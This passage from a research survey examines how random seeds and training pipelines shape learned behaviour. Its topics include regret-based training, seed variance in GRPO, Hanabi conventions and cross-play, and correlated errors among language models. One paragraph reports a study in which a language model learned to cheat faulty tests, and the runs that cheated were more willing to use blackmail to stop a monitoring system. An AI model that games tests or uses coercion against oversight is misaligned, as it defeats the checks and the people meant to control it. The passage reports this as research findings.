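V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary, a program that selects training levels, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. An agent that always goes to the corner will soon face many mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected reward is within ε of the best possible on any later mixture of these levels.

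The method helped but was not fully reliable. In two of three test games, ordinary training succeeded only when informative levels made up at least about 10% of the total; in the third, about 1% was enough. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a game where agents earn rewards by opening chests but tend to hoard keys, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own past attempts, which rarely came close. It worked well when given the true maximum. The approach also requires that the adversary can find or create informative levels and that the reward is correct in them. For complex tasks, designers may not have thought of the situations in which two goals conflict, let alone specified the right reward for them.

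Armstrong and colleagues instead had a person choose between two hypotheses about what had earned the reward. Their agent formed these hypotheses from unrewarded levels with the coin in new places. After training on the chosen one, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The result is hard to assess because the algorithm is proprietary.

### Seeds in the reinforcement learning of language models

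Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Studies of how much the seed affects the results of this training have used only a few runs each.

Some of these studies found large differences in skill. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), two of four runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles reached 43–47% accuracy, while the other two collapsed to 7.7%. Versions that adjusted puzzle difficulty during training avoided such collapses. Larger models trained on programming varied much less. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.5 percentage points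 for 32-billion-parameter models and about 0.7–1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter ones. The two studies' tasks and methods differ too much to attribute the smaller variation to model size alone. *SD-Search* (2026) found that 3-billion-parameter models varied slightly more across five seeds with two reinforcement-learning methods than with a supervised one.

Differences between seeds can also look like effects of the reward. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One reward formula led to a score of 0.520 and another to 0.549, but scores varied at least as much across repeated runs with a single formula. Mendi and Bent also describe how GRPO can preserve a mistake. If all the model's answers to a question agree, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question even when every answer is wrong.

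*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the closest parallel to a difference in goals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. The model learned to cheat in some training runs but not in others. Only the models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Chance discoveries early in training may therefore affect much more than the task itself, as in the example of the two exits.

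The runs that cheated had overall misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained other copies on documents that described this kind of cheating as acceptable. Those copies scored from 0.37 to 0.55, so changing the pipeline affected scores more than changing the seed did. All the runs shared one pre-trained model, as in McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment, so fully independent runs might differ more.

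In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the political opinions of models trained with different random seeds. They trained three models of 7–8 billion parameters on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and scored each model from 0 (always the Republican answer) to 1 (always the Democratic one). Across models and methods, the typical standard deviation over three seeds was between 0.012 and 0.076. For two of the models, it was 0.064 when GRPO followed supervised training, compared with 0.033 and 0.023 for supervised training alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spread was larger with GRPO because it learns from answers the model samples itself, so different seeds produce different answers and rewards. In the third model, however, the spread was smaller with GRPO than with supervised training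 alone. When the second stage instead used fixed pairs of better and worse answers, the spread was smaller than for supervised training alone in all three models.

The data mattered far more than the seed. Raising the share of Democratic answers in the supervised training data from 0 to 100% raised one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99. But these scores come from reworded versions of training questions, where the seed can make the least difference.

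## Hanabi agents that play well only with their own copies

Agents that learn to work as a team can score nearly perfectly with their own copies and still fail when paired with agents from a separate training run. The best-known evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

### Too few hints

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI. The deck has five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point per card, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team earns tokens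 back by discarding cards or finishing stacks. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores 0 if it loses all three.

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints per game, too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If partners only point out a green card when it can be played immediately, "green" also means "play this". Such a regularity is a convention because other regularities could have solved the same coordination problem equally well.

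Agents usually learn Hanabi through self-play, which means training with copies of themselves. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. If J(i, j) is the average score when the agent from run i takes the first seat and the agent from run j the second, then for S runs

self-play score = (1/S) Σᵢ J(i, i)

cross-play score = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} J(i, j)

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, compared the two scores for four training methods. All four used SAD, then the best learning method for Hanabi. Some added Other-Play, the paper's new method, or an extra task in which the agent predicted whether its own cards could be played or discarded.

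| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD, the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores hardly differ, so they don't reveal the failures in cross-play. In one badly matched SAD pair, one agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

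These agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so they differed in design as well as seed. But changing the seed alone can produce the same failure. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied only the seed in a standard learning method. Teams of four scored 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play.

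### Why reward cannot choose a convention

Hu and colleagues explain the failure with a matching game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Suppose an agent at the start of self-play pulls lever 3 with probability 0.11 and each of the others with probability about 0.10. Its copy does the same, so pulling lever 3 earns 0.11 on average, while the other full-paying levers earn about 0.10 and the tenth lever earns 0.09. Training makes lever 3 more likely, which raises its average reward, until the agent always pulls it. Another run may start out slightly more likely to pull lever 7 and end up always pulling that. Each agent earns 1 with its own copy, but the two earn nothing together. Two runs settle on the same lever one time in nine, so the average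 cross-play reward is 0.11.

More training would not help. Swapping the labels of levers 3 and 7 doesn't change the game, so the two conventions earn equal rewards. Training on reward alone therefore favors neither, and the starting weights and other chance events determine which one the agents learn.

Two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss don't have this problem. As Bard and colleagues point out, optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable, because each guarantees its result against any opponent. Two chess programs could therefore play very differently without either being weaker, whereas partners in a cooperative game score lower when their conventions differ.

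### Training with shuffled labels

Other-Play changes the objective so that an agent can't rely on its partner sharing its arbitrary choices. Let π¹ and π² be the policies in the two seats, and let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Self-play looks for the policies that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average over all such relabellings:

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine levers that give a reward of 1. If both agents learn to pull lever 3, the shuffle makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average reward is 0.11. No other lever gives the same reward as the tenth, so the shuffle leaves it in place and a pair that pulls it always gets 0.9. Other-Play therefore chooses the tenth lever, which ordinary self-play would avoid.

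In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 5! = 120 ways of swapping the five colours, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes. In each training game, every agent sees the colours through its own random relabelling, so a hint that one agent gives as "red" may reach its partner as "blue". This breaks a code in which red means "discard your first card", but doesn't affect hints about numbers.

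Other-Play also helped with human partners. Hu and colleagues asked 20 people from a board-game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Games with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. However, the trial was small, and the two agents differed in more than the use of Other-Play.

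Shuffling colours removes only the conventions that treat colours differently. One of the Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are shuffled.

The Other-Play objective can also have several best solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Both must begin at random. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching. Two players who follow the same rule score 0.5 on average, because half of all games begin with a match, and those games always end with another. If one player repeats and the other switches, a match in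 the first round is always followed by a mismatch in the second, and their average score is −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues fixed this with a tie-breaking function, a shared formula that ranks the best policies so that every run chooses the same one. They consider this fix unsatisfactory because the designers must agree on an arbitrary formula in advance. A natural preference, such as repeating whatever worked, would be a better tie-breaker, but they argue that some games have no plausible preference of this kind.

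### Methods that close the gap

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained agents to choose each move as if a player acting at random had made all the earlier moves. If a random player hints that a card is green, the hint shows only that the card is green, not whether to play it. The first level of training therefore produces an agent without conventions. At the second level, the agent interprets earlier moves as if a first-level agent had made them, and so on. In theory each level has only one solution, so separate runs should build the same conventions in the same order. The method doesn't need a list of symmetries.

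First-level agents scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 and 23.76, so they kept most of the benefit of conventions when they played with different partners.

Forkel and colleagues obtained better results by changing one setting in an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. During training, they used an unusually large entropy bonus, a common feature that rewards the agent for spreading its choices over many actions. They then had the finished agent always take its most probable action. The table shows their results for one network design. The weak bonus had a weight of 0.01 and the strong one 0.05, or 0.08 for five players.

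| Players | Weak bonus, self-play | Weak bonus, cross-play | Strong bonus, self-play | Strong bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A second network design raised the cross-play scores to 24.46, 24.55, 24.30 and 23.59. The previous best two-player score was 24.30. Each figure comes from only four or five runs, but the effect of the bonus is far larger than differences between runs could explain.

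The bonus works because it counteracts the small early biases that self-play would otherwise amplify. Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus is above some threshold, an idealised version of the training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. As with weight decay in the two-feature example, a single training setting determines whether the seed affects the result.

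The shared policy may be poor, though. In the lever game, agents that pull levers almost at random match on each lever about equally often, so the lever with a reward of 0.9 gives them the lowest average reward and they never learn to prefer it. Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in a game where one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog behind a barrier and her partner, Bob, has to guess which it is. A correct guess scores 10 points. Alice can remove the barrier, which reduces that score to 2, or end the game and score 1. With a strong bonus, Bob guesses too randomly for removing the barrier to be worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer play well.

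### Agreement among seeds of one method

A high cross-play score may only mean that a training method always arrives at the same convention. In *Off-Belief Learning*, separately trained Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 points with each other, and they consistently used number hints to tell a partner to play a card. They averaged only 4.05 when Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent that had received extra reward early in training for hinting colours. With an agent trained to imitate human players, they averaged 8.55, while fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with the same partner.

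Smaller changes to the pipeline seem to matter less. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 11 versions of the code, which differed in details like the type of network and the learning-rate schedule. Pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The result covers one method in one game, and all 11 versions came from one team, which had discarded another 11 that played badly even in self-play.

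*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares how much trained agents and people rely on conventions in Hanabi. It calculates how often plays should fail if players knew only what the hints literally revealed, then subtracts the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for first-level off-belief agents, 21.7 for fifth-level agents and 26.2 for people from an online community that teaches its conventions. People and the higher-level agents had similar differences in most situations. The main exception was hints about one card that are meant to convey something about another, which people used successfully and no agent level learned to use nearly as well. The measure shows where players rely on conventions but not what their hints mean, so two teams with equal figures could still misunderstand each other.

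### Language models that invent a shared convention

Language models can fail in the same way without any self-play training. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave several models a version of the cat-and-dog game in which removing the barrier loses 5 points. Alice can also signal without losing points by turning on a light, but nothing in the rules links the light to either animal. Her best plan with an unknown partner is to remove the barrier, which guarantees a total of 5 points.

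In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and used the light to mean "cat", acknowledging in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "light on" naturally meant "dog". Gemini did well with its own copies because it used its code consistently, but GPT-5.2 had no consistent code. GPT-5.2 paid to remove the barrier about 75% of the time with an unspecified partner, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. In the other cases it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

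More capable models did not reliably choose the safe plan more often. The small model Qwen3-14B usually chose it, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. With a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models chose the safe plan consistently. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where players had to develop a convention during play.

### Different conventions and different goals

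*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal choose incompatible strategies, from conflict, where their goals differ. The Hanabi results are miscoordination, because both agents trained for the same team score and would score more if either adopted the other's conventions. In the lever game, an agent that pulls lever 3 while its partner pulls lever 7 could raise its reward from 0 to 1 by switching to lever 7. The maze agents that preferred different objects would have no such reason to switch.

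*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that miscoordination should become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but that conflict could get worse. Differences in agents' conventions are therefore weak evidence that their goals differ.

It is harder to tell from behaviour alone which goal an agent has. An agent with a fixed policy keeps pulling lever 3 whatever its partner does, so an observer could equally well describe it as wanting the reward or wanting lever 3. Bard and colleagues proposed a version of the Hanabi test that could help, in which an agent sees ten of its future partner's games before playing. If the agent then gave up its own conventions and adopted its partner's, that would be good evidence that it was pursuing the score.

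## Language models from different companies compared

Competing language model companies keep most details of their training pipelines private, and their models differ in seed, size, data and fine-tuning all at once. If the models still behave alike, many different pipelines may lead to the same behaviour, or the companies may have drawn on the same material. Most comparisons measure how alike the models are, but few provide evidence to distinguish these explanations.

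### The same wrong answers

Shared mistakes are better evidence that two language models are similar than shared correct answers are. Any two models that correctly name the capital of France will both answer Paris, so their agreement shows little. But a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, so two unrelated models that both get it wrong should often give different ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Two models that were both wrong chose the same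 answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

In Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies are expected to agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. Coming from the same company raises expected agreement by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy matters more, with expected agreement at 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average and 52% when both are one standard deviation less accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or a base architecture added about 7 or 8 points.

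Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a version of κ, the chance-corrected agreement score used earlier for the Pythia runs. It counts all agreement, right or wrong. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, and each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, then

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

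κ measures how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would predict. Two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them (0.64 + 0.04/3) if they made mistakes independently and chose evenly among the wrong options. If they agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. κ was higher in the more accurate bands.

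### Three problems with the chance baseline

Both baselines are calculated as if all questions were equally hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each have a 95% chance of getting an easy question right and a 35% chance with a hard one. Their results are otherwise unrelated. Each model has an accuracy of 65%, so the baseline for both being right or both being wrong is 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of questions. The actual figure is 72.5%, which gives a κ of 0.40 that comes entirely from the differences in question difficulty.

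Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for both problems with a method from exam design called item response theory. For each answer option i and model j, they estimated the probability that the model handles the option correctly (choosing it if it is right, or avoiding it if it is wrong):

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

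Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the option is, aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They then checked whether two models still departed from these predictions in the same places. On both leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

That doesn't show that the models err independently. The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so the method counts a misconception shared by every model as a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting only the HELM data from OpenAI's models. These models surely have a lot in common, but they no longer appeared correlated. The correlation returned as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data can't show which reading is right.

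Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used all the others to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. The pairs still agreed more than the baseline predicted, with a κ of about 0.14. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate to predict how often both will be wrong, so differences in question difficulty could account for part of the excess.

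Benchmark answer keys can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the original benchmarks it checked, bad questions and wrong labels caused the majority of models' apparent errors. This matters for the finding that accurate models share more errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and models otherwise make unrelated mistakes. Two models that know 60% of the true answers would agree on about 36% of the questions that both appear to get wrong. Two that know 95% would agree on about 89%, because most of their apparent shared errors would be true answers to mislabelled questions.

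So some of the trend with accuracy could come from models agreeing on correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Mislabelling is a poorer explanation for the weaker models, which gave the same answer on about half of the HELM questions they both got wrong. Models from different companies probably do share some mistakes, but fewer than the comparison of 60% with 33% suggests.

### Strong models as judges

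Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and several judges together if they want more certainty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how independent such judges are. Each judge saw two answers to a prompt and picked the better one, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels from a benchmark called RewardBench. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

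n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Five small models and all six large ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

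The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six large models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a large model and a small one was only 0.07. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation among large models. However, Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and what is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

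Wrong labels could again explain part of the RewardBench result. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time, but their correlation was even higher, at 0.60. With that many errors, mislabelled items are less likely to be the main cause. The judges may instead apply similar standards of safety that differ from those used for the labels.

### Forecasting errors

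Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like one source with some noise.

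The figure of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because of how Spiro defines an error:

error = forecast probability − outcome

The outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, is the same for every forecaster. Suppose that half the events happen, and that two people who know nothing about them give unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between GPT-4o's and Claude's errors. Spiro takes the human range from earlier research, so it is a fair comparison only if that research used the same formula and similar questions.

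All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared tendency because a bias in the same direction doesn't follow from the formula, though three models are a small sample.

### Open-ended answers

Language models from different companies give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They turned the answers into vectors with a text-embedding model and found that the average cosine similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt was between 71% and 82%, depending on the pair of models. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river and some called it a weaver. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries,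 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

Two answers to the same prompt have a topic in common, so they will be fairly similar whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers from the whole collection have a similarity of only 10–20%, but they caution that this is no matched baseline, since most such pairs answer different prompts. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) proposes comparing different models' answers with repeated answers from a single model, because both kinds of pair share a prompt. Its score is

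N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where each D is an average distance between answers. For 18 models, the embedding distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N is 0.905. On this scale, 1 would mean that switching companies adds no variety at all. But the random pairs in the formula still differ in topic, which pushes N towards 1. The distances themselves show that answers from two models are about 74% further apart than two answers from one model. The models therefore have recognisable differences within a narrow range.

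A human baseline would show whether the prompts cause the narrow range. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did, so the prompts are probably not the only cause.

Answers with similar meanings are also a poor guide to shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou found almost the same excess of shared errors in pairs of models whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning (0.141) as in pairs whose answers were furthest apart (0.139). Another measure, which used a compression program to detect common patterns in the order of characters after allowing for character frequency, did predict shared errors. The excess fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar.

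### Task preferences

Models from different companies also tend to choose the same kinds of work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers repeatedly choose between two questions and answer the one they chose. The questions fell into ten categories, and each model made 900 choices. When the categories were ranked by each model's preferences, the median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79. Nearly all the models favoured explaining concepts and solving technical problems over recommending products or making ethical judgments.

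Part of this agreement comes from the design. Wang and colleagues wrote the questions in the most popular category to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything, so we would expect models to choose them.

Agreement was lower for longer professional tasks, such as work from real estate or scientific services, with correlations around 0.5–0.6 and almost no correlation between some pairs of models. Agreement also varied by activity when the models had free time. Of 400 essays on topics they chose themselves, a labelling model classified 84% as "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. But when given a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Similar writing is therefore weak evidence that models will act similarly as agents, and preferring some tasks to others is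 not the same as having a goal.

### Conflicts between values

The clearest differences between companies appear when a request brings two reasonable principles into conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user asks for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson, so creative freedom conflicts with moral instruction. Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two of the models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of them did on more than 70,000.

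For many values, models from the same company resembled each other. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and technical excellence, while Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Models did not group by company for other values, including business effectiveness and social equity. Some models expressed business effectiveness about 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that companies focus less on such values when they train a model's character.

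These figures exaggerate how much the models differ in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be divisive and then counted values only on those that produced high disagreement. A Claude model also did the scoring and named the values. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so readers can't tell whether a trait is typical of the company's models or specific to that one. Some differences also come from outside the network. Claude Opus 4 refused many harmless biology questions that Claude Sonnet 4 answered, mainly because Anthropic had added a separate filter to Opus.

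Still, selection for disagreement doesn't explain why the answers cluster by company. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports another difference between companies' models. When a question about the AI industry mentioned the model's own maker, Claude models answered more favourably about Anthropic than about other companies, GPT models were neutral about OpenAI, and Gemini models leaned against Google.

We would expect roughly this pattern if models learn shared knowledge and writing habits from shared text, and companies then train them to have different characters. Zhang and colleagues mention pre-training data, alignment data and each company's written principles as possible causes, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of each.

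### Four common sources

The most obvious alternative to independent convergence is that the models trained on overlapping web text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many leading models probably draw on the same collections, especially those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Shared text should have the strongest effect on obscure subjects, where only a few documents exist. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Spiro found a hint that some shared errors predate the models. Across five topics, the biases of human forecasters before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the three models, although five topics are too few to be sure (p = 0.053).

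Models may also learn from each other's outputs, either because developers train on them deliberately or because the outputs have spread across the web. Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers to limit this problem, but models from different companies can still share an origin. On HELM, a model from the company Writer and one from Google were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. The Pythia runs differed only in seed and still disagreed much more, so separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, even with the same recipe. A common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's data is more plausible. If a link this strong can go unannounced, weaker ones could be common, and none of these studies measures how much such links contribute to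 the similarity between models.

Post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, is a third possible cause of the similarity. Companies use similar methods and reward similar kinds of helpfulness. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared errors was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that much of the sameness is already present after pre-training. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been through post-training, using about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to format a metaphor, but none was about the five topics tested later or used the images that the model came to favour. The fine-tuned model still favoured a particular image for four of the five topics.

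Fortier and colleagues then tried to change the favourites. Adding one example with the model's most common image for a topic raised that image's share to 48–92%, depending on the topic. When they added one example with an unlikely food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and the river was still the most common image for time, at 48%. Five to seven copies of the example were enough to teach the new image, so fine-tuning can introduce a habit if the example is repeated enough. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can reveal a habit from pre-training. However, it used a single model, and it can't show whether the habit came from human writers or from chatbot text in the pre-training data.

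Hossain and colleagues' results are also evidence against post-training being the sole cause. When they trained three small models as judges with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

Finally, companies copy each other's methods. Nearly all large language models are transformers that learn to predict the next token. The architecture may not matter much, because Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, a design without the usual attention mechanism, may not be enough to make a model's errors more distinctive. Mamba models still share their training objective and data with the others, so these remain possible explanations. Copied methods and data could also make models' internal representations similar, so finding that similarity as well as similar behaviour doesn't make independent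 convergence more likely.

### Separating the truth from a common source

Language models from different companies could give the same answers because they have converged on the truth or because they were trained on the same text. Where that text is accurate, both explanations predict the same behaviour. Telling them apart requires questions on which the text is wrong, and models that were not trained on the same text.

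Researchers could build two large collections of documents, A and B, with no documents in common and no text written by language models. They would train several models on each, with different seeds and separately designed post-training. They would also plant some false claims only in A and others only in B. Natural text isn't enough because people who have never met can hold the same misconception, which could then appear in both collections.

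The most informative claims would be false ones that a reader could correct from other documents in the same collection. For example, A might state the wrong boiling point for a compound but also contain measurements that a model could use to work out the right one. If better models converge on the truth, those trained on A should give the right answer more often as they improve, and so agree with those trained on B. If agreement comes mainly from a common source, models trained on A should keep giving A's false answer, which models trained on B should not give.

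The same models could show how much shared training text increases agreement on other questions. Suppose that two models trained on the same collection choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models trained on different collections do so 35% of the time. Chance alone would give 33%. Nearly all the agreement above chance would then come from shared documents. If models trained on different collections also agreed close to 60% of the time, the cause would have to be something the collections or pipelines still had in common, such as the training objective or the way people write.

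Existing commercial models don't allow this comparison, because outsiders don't know which documents any two of them share. For metaphors and values, there is often no agreed truth to converge on, so the nearest equivalent would be to check whether models trained on collections A and B still favour the same metaphors and values, and whether the writers of the two collections did too.

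## What changing only the random seed leaves untested

Models from different companies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. Repeated runs that change only the random seed isolate its effect, but only within a single training pipeline. In the parentheses experiment, for example, an engineer who trained only one-layer networks could have tried a thousand more seeds without finding the nesting rule, which some deeper networks learned. Networks can therefore differ little across seeds even if changing the pipeline would produce very different ones.

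### Eighty-two image classifiers

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image classifiers to see how different changes to training affect a network's mistakes. They compared each model with the same base model, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Most comparisons used only models with 74–78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in their mistakes would not just reflect differences in accuracy.

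Their measure, error inconsistency, is the share of test pictures that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. Two models with 76% accuracy would score 0% if they failed on the same pictures, and 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36% if their mistakes were unrelated. The table covers the models in the accuracy band. Its last column gives the accuracy of an ensemble that averages the predictions of the base model and the other model.

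| What differs from the base model | Models | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 1 | 8.5% | 77.3% |
| Settings, such as the learning rate | 26 | 8.5–11.3% | 76.7–77.5% |
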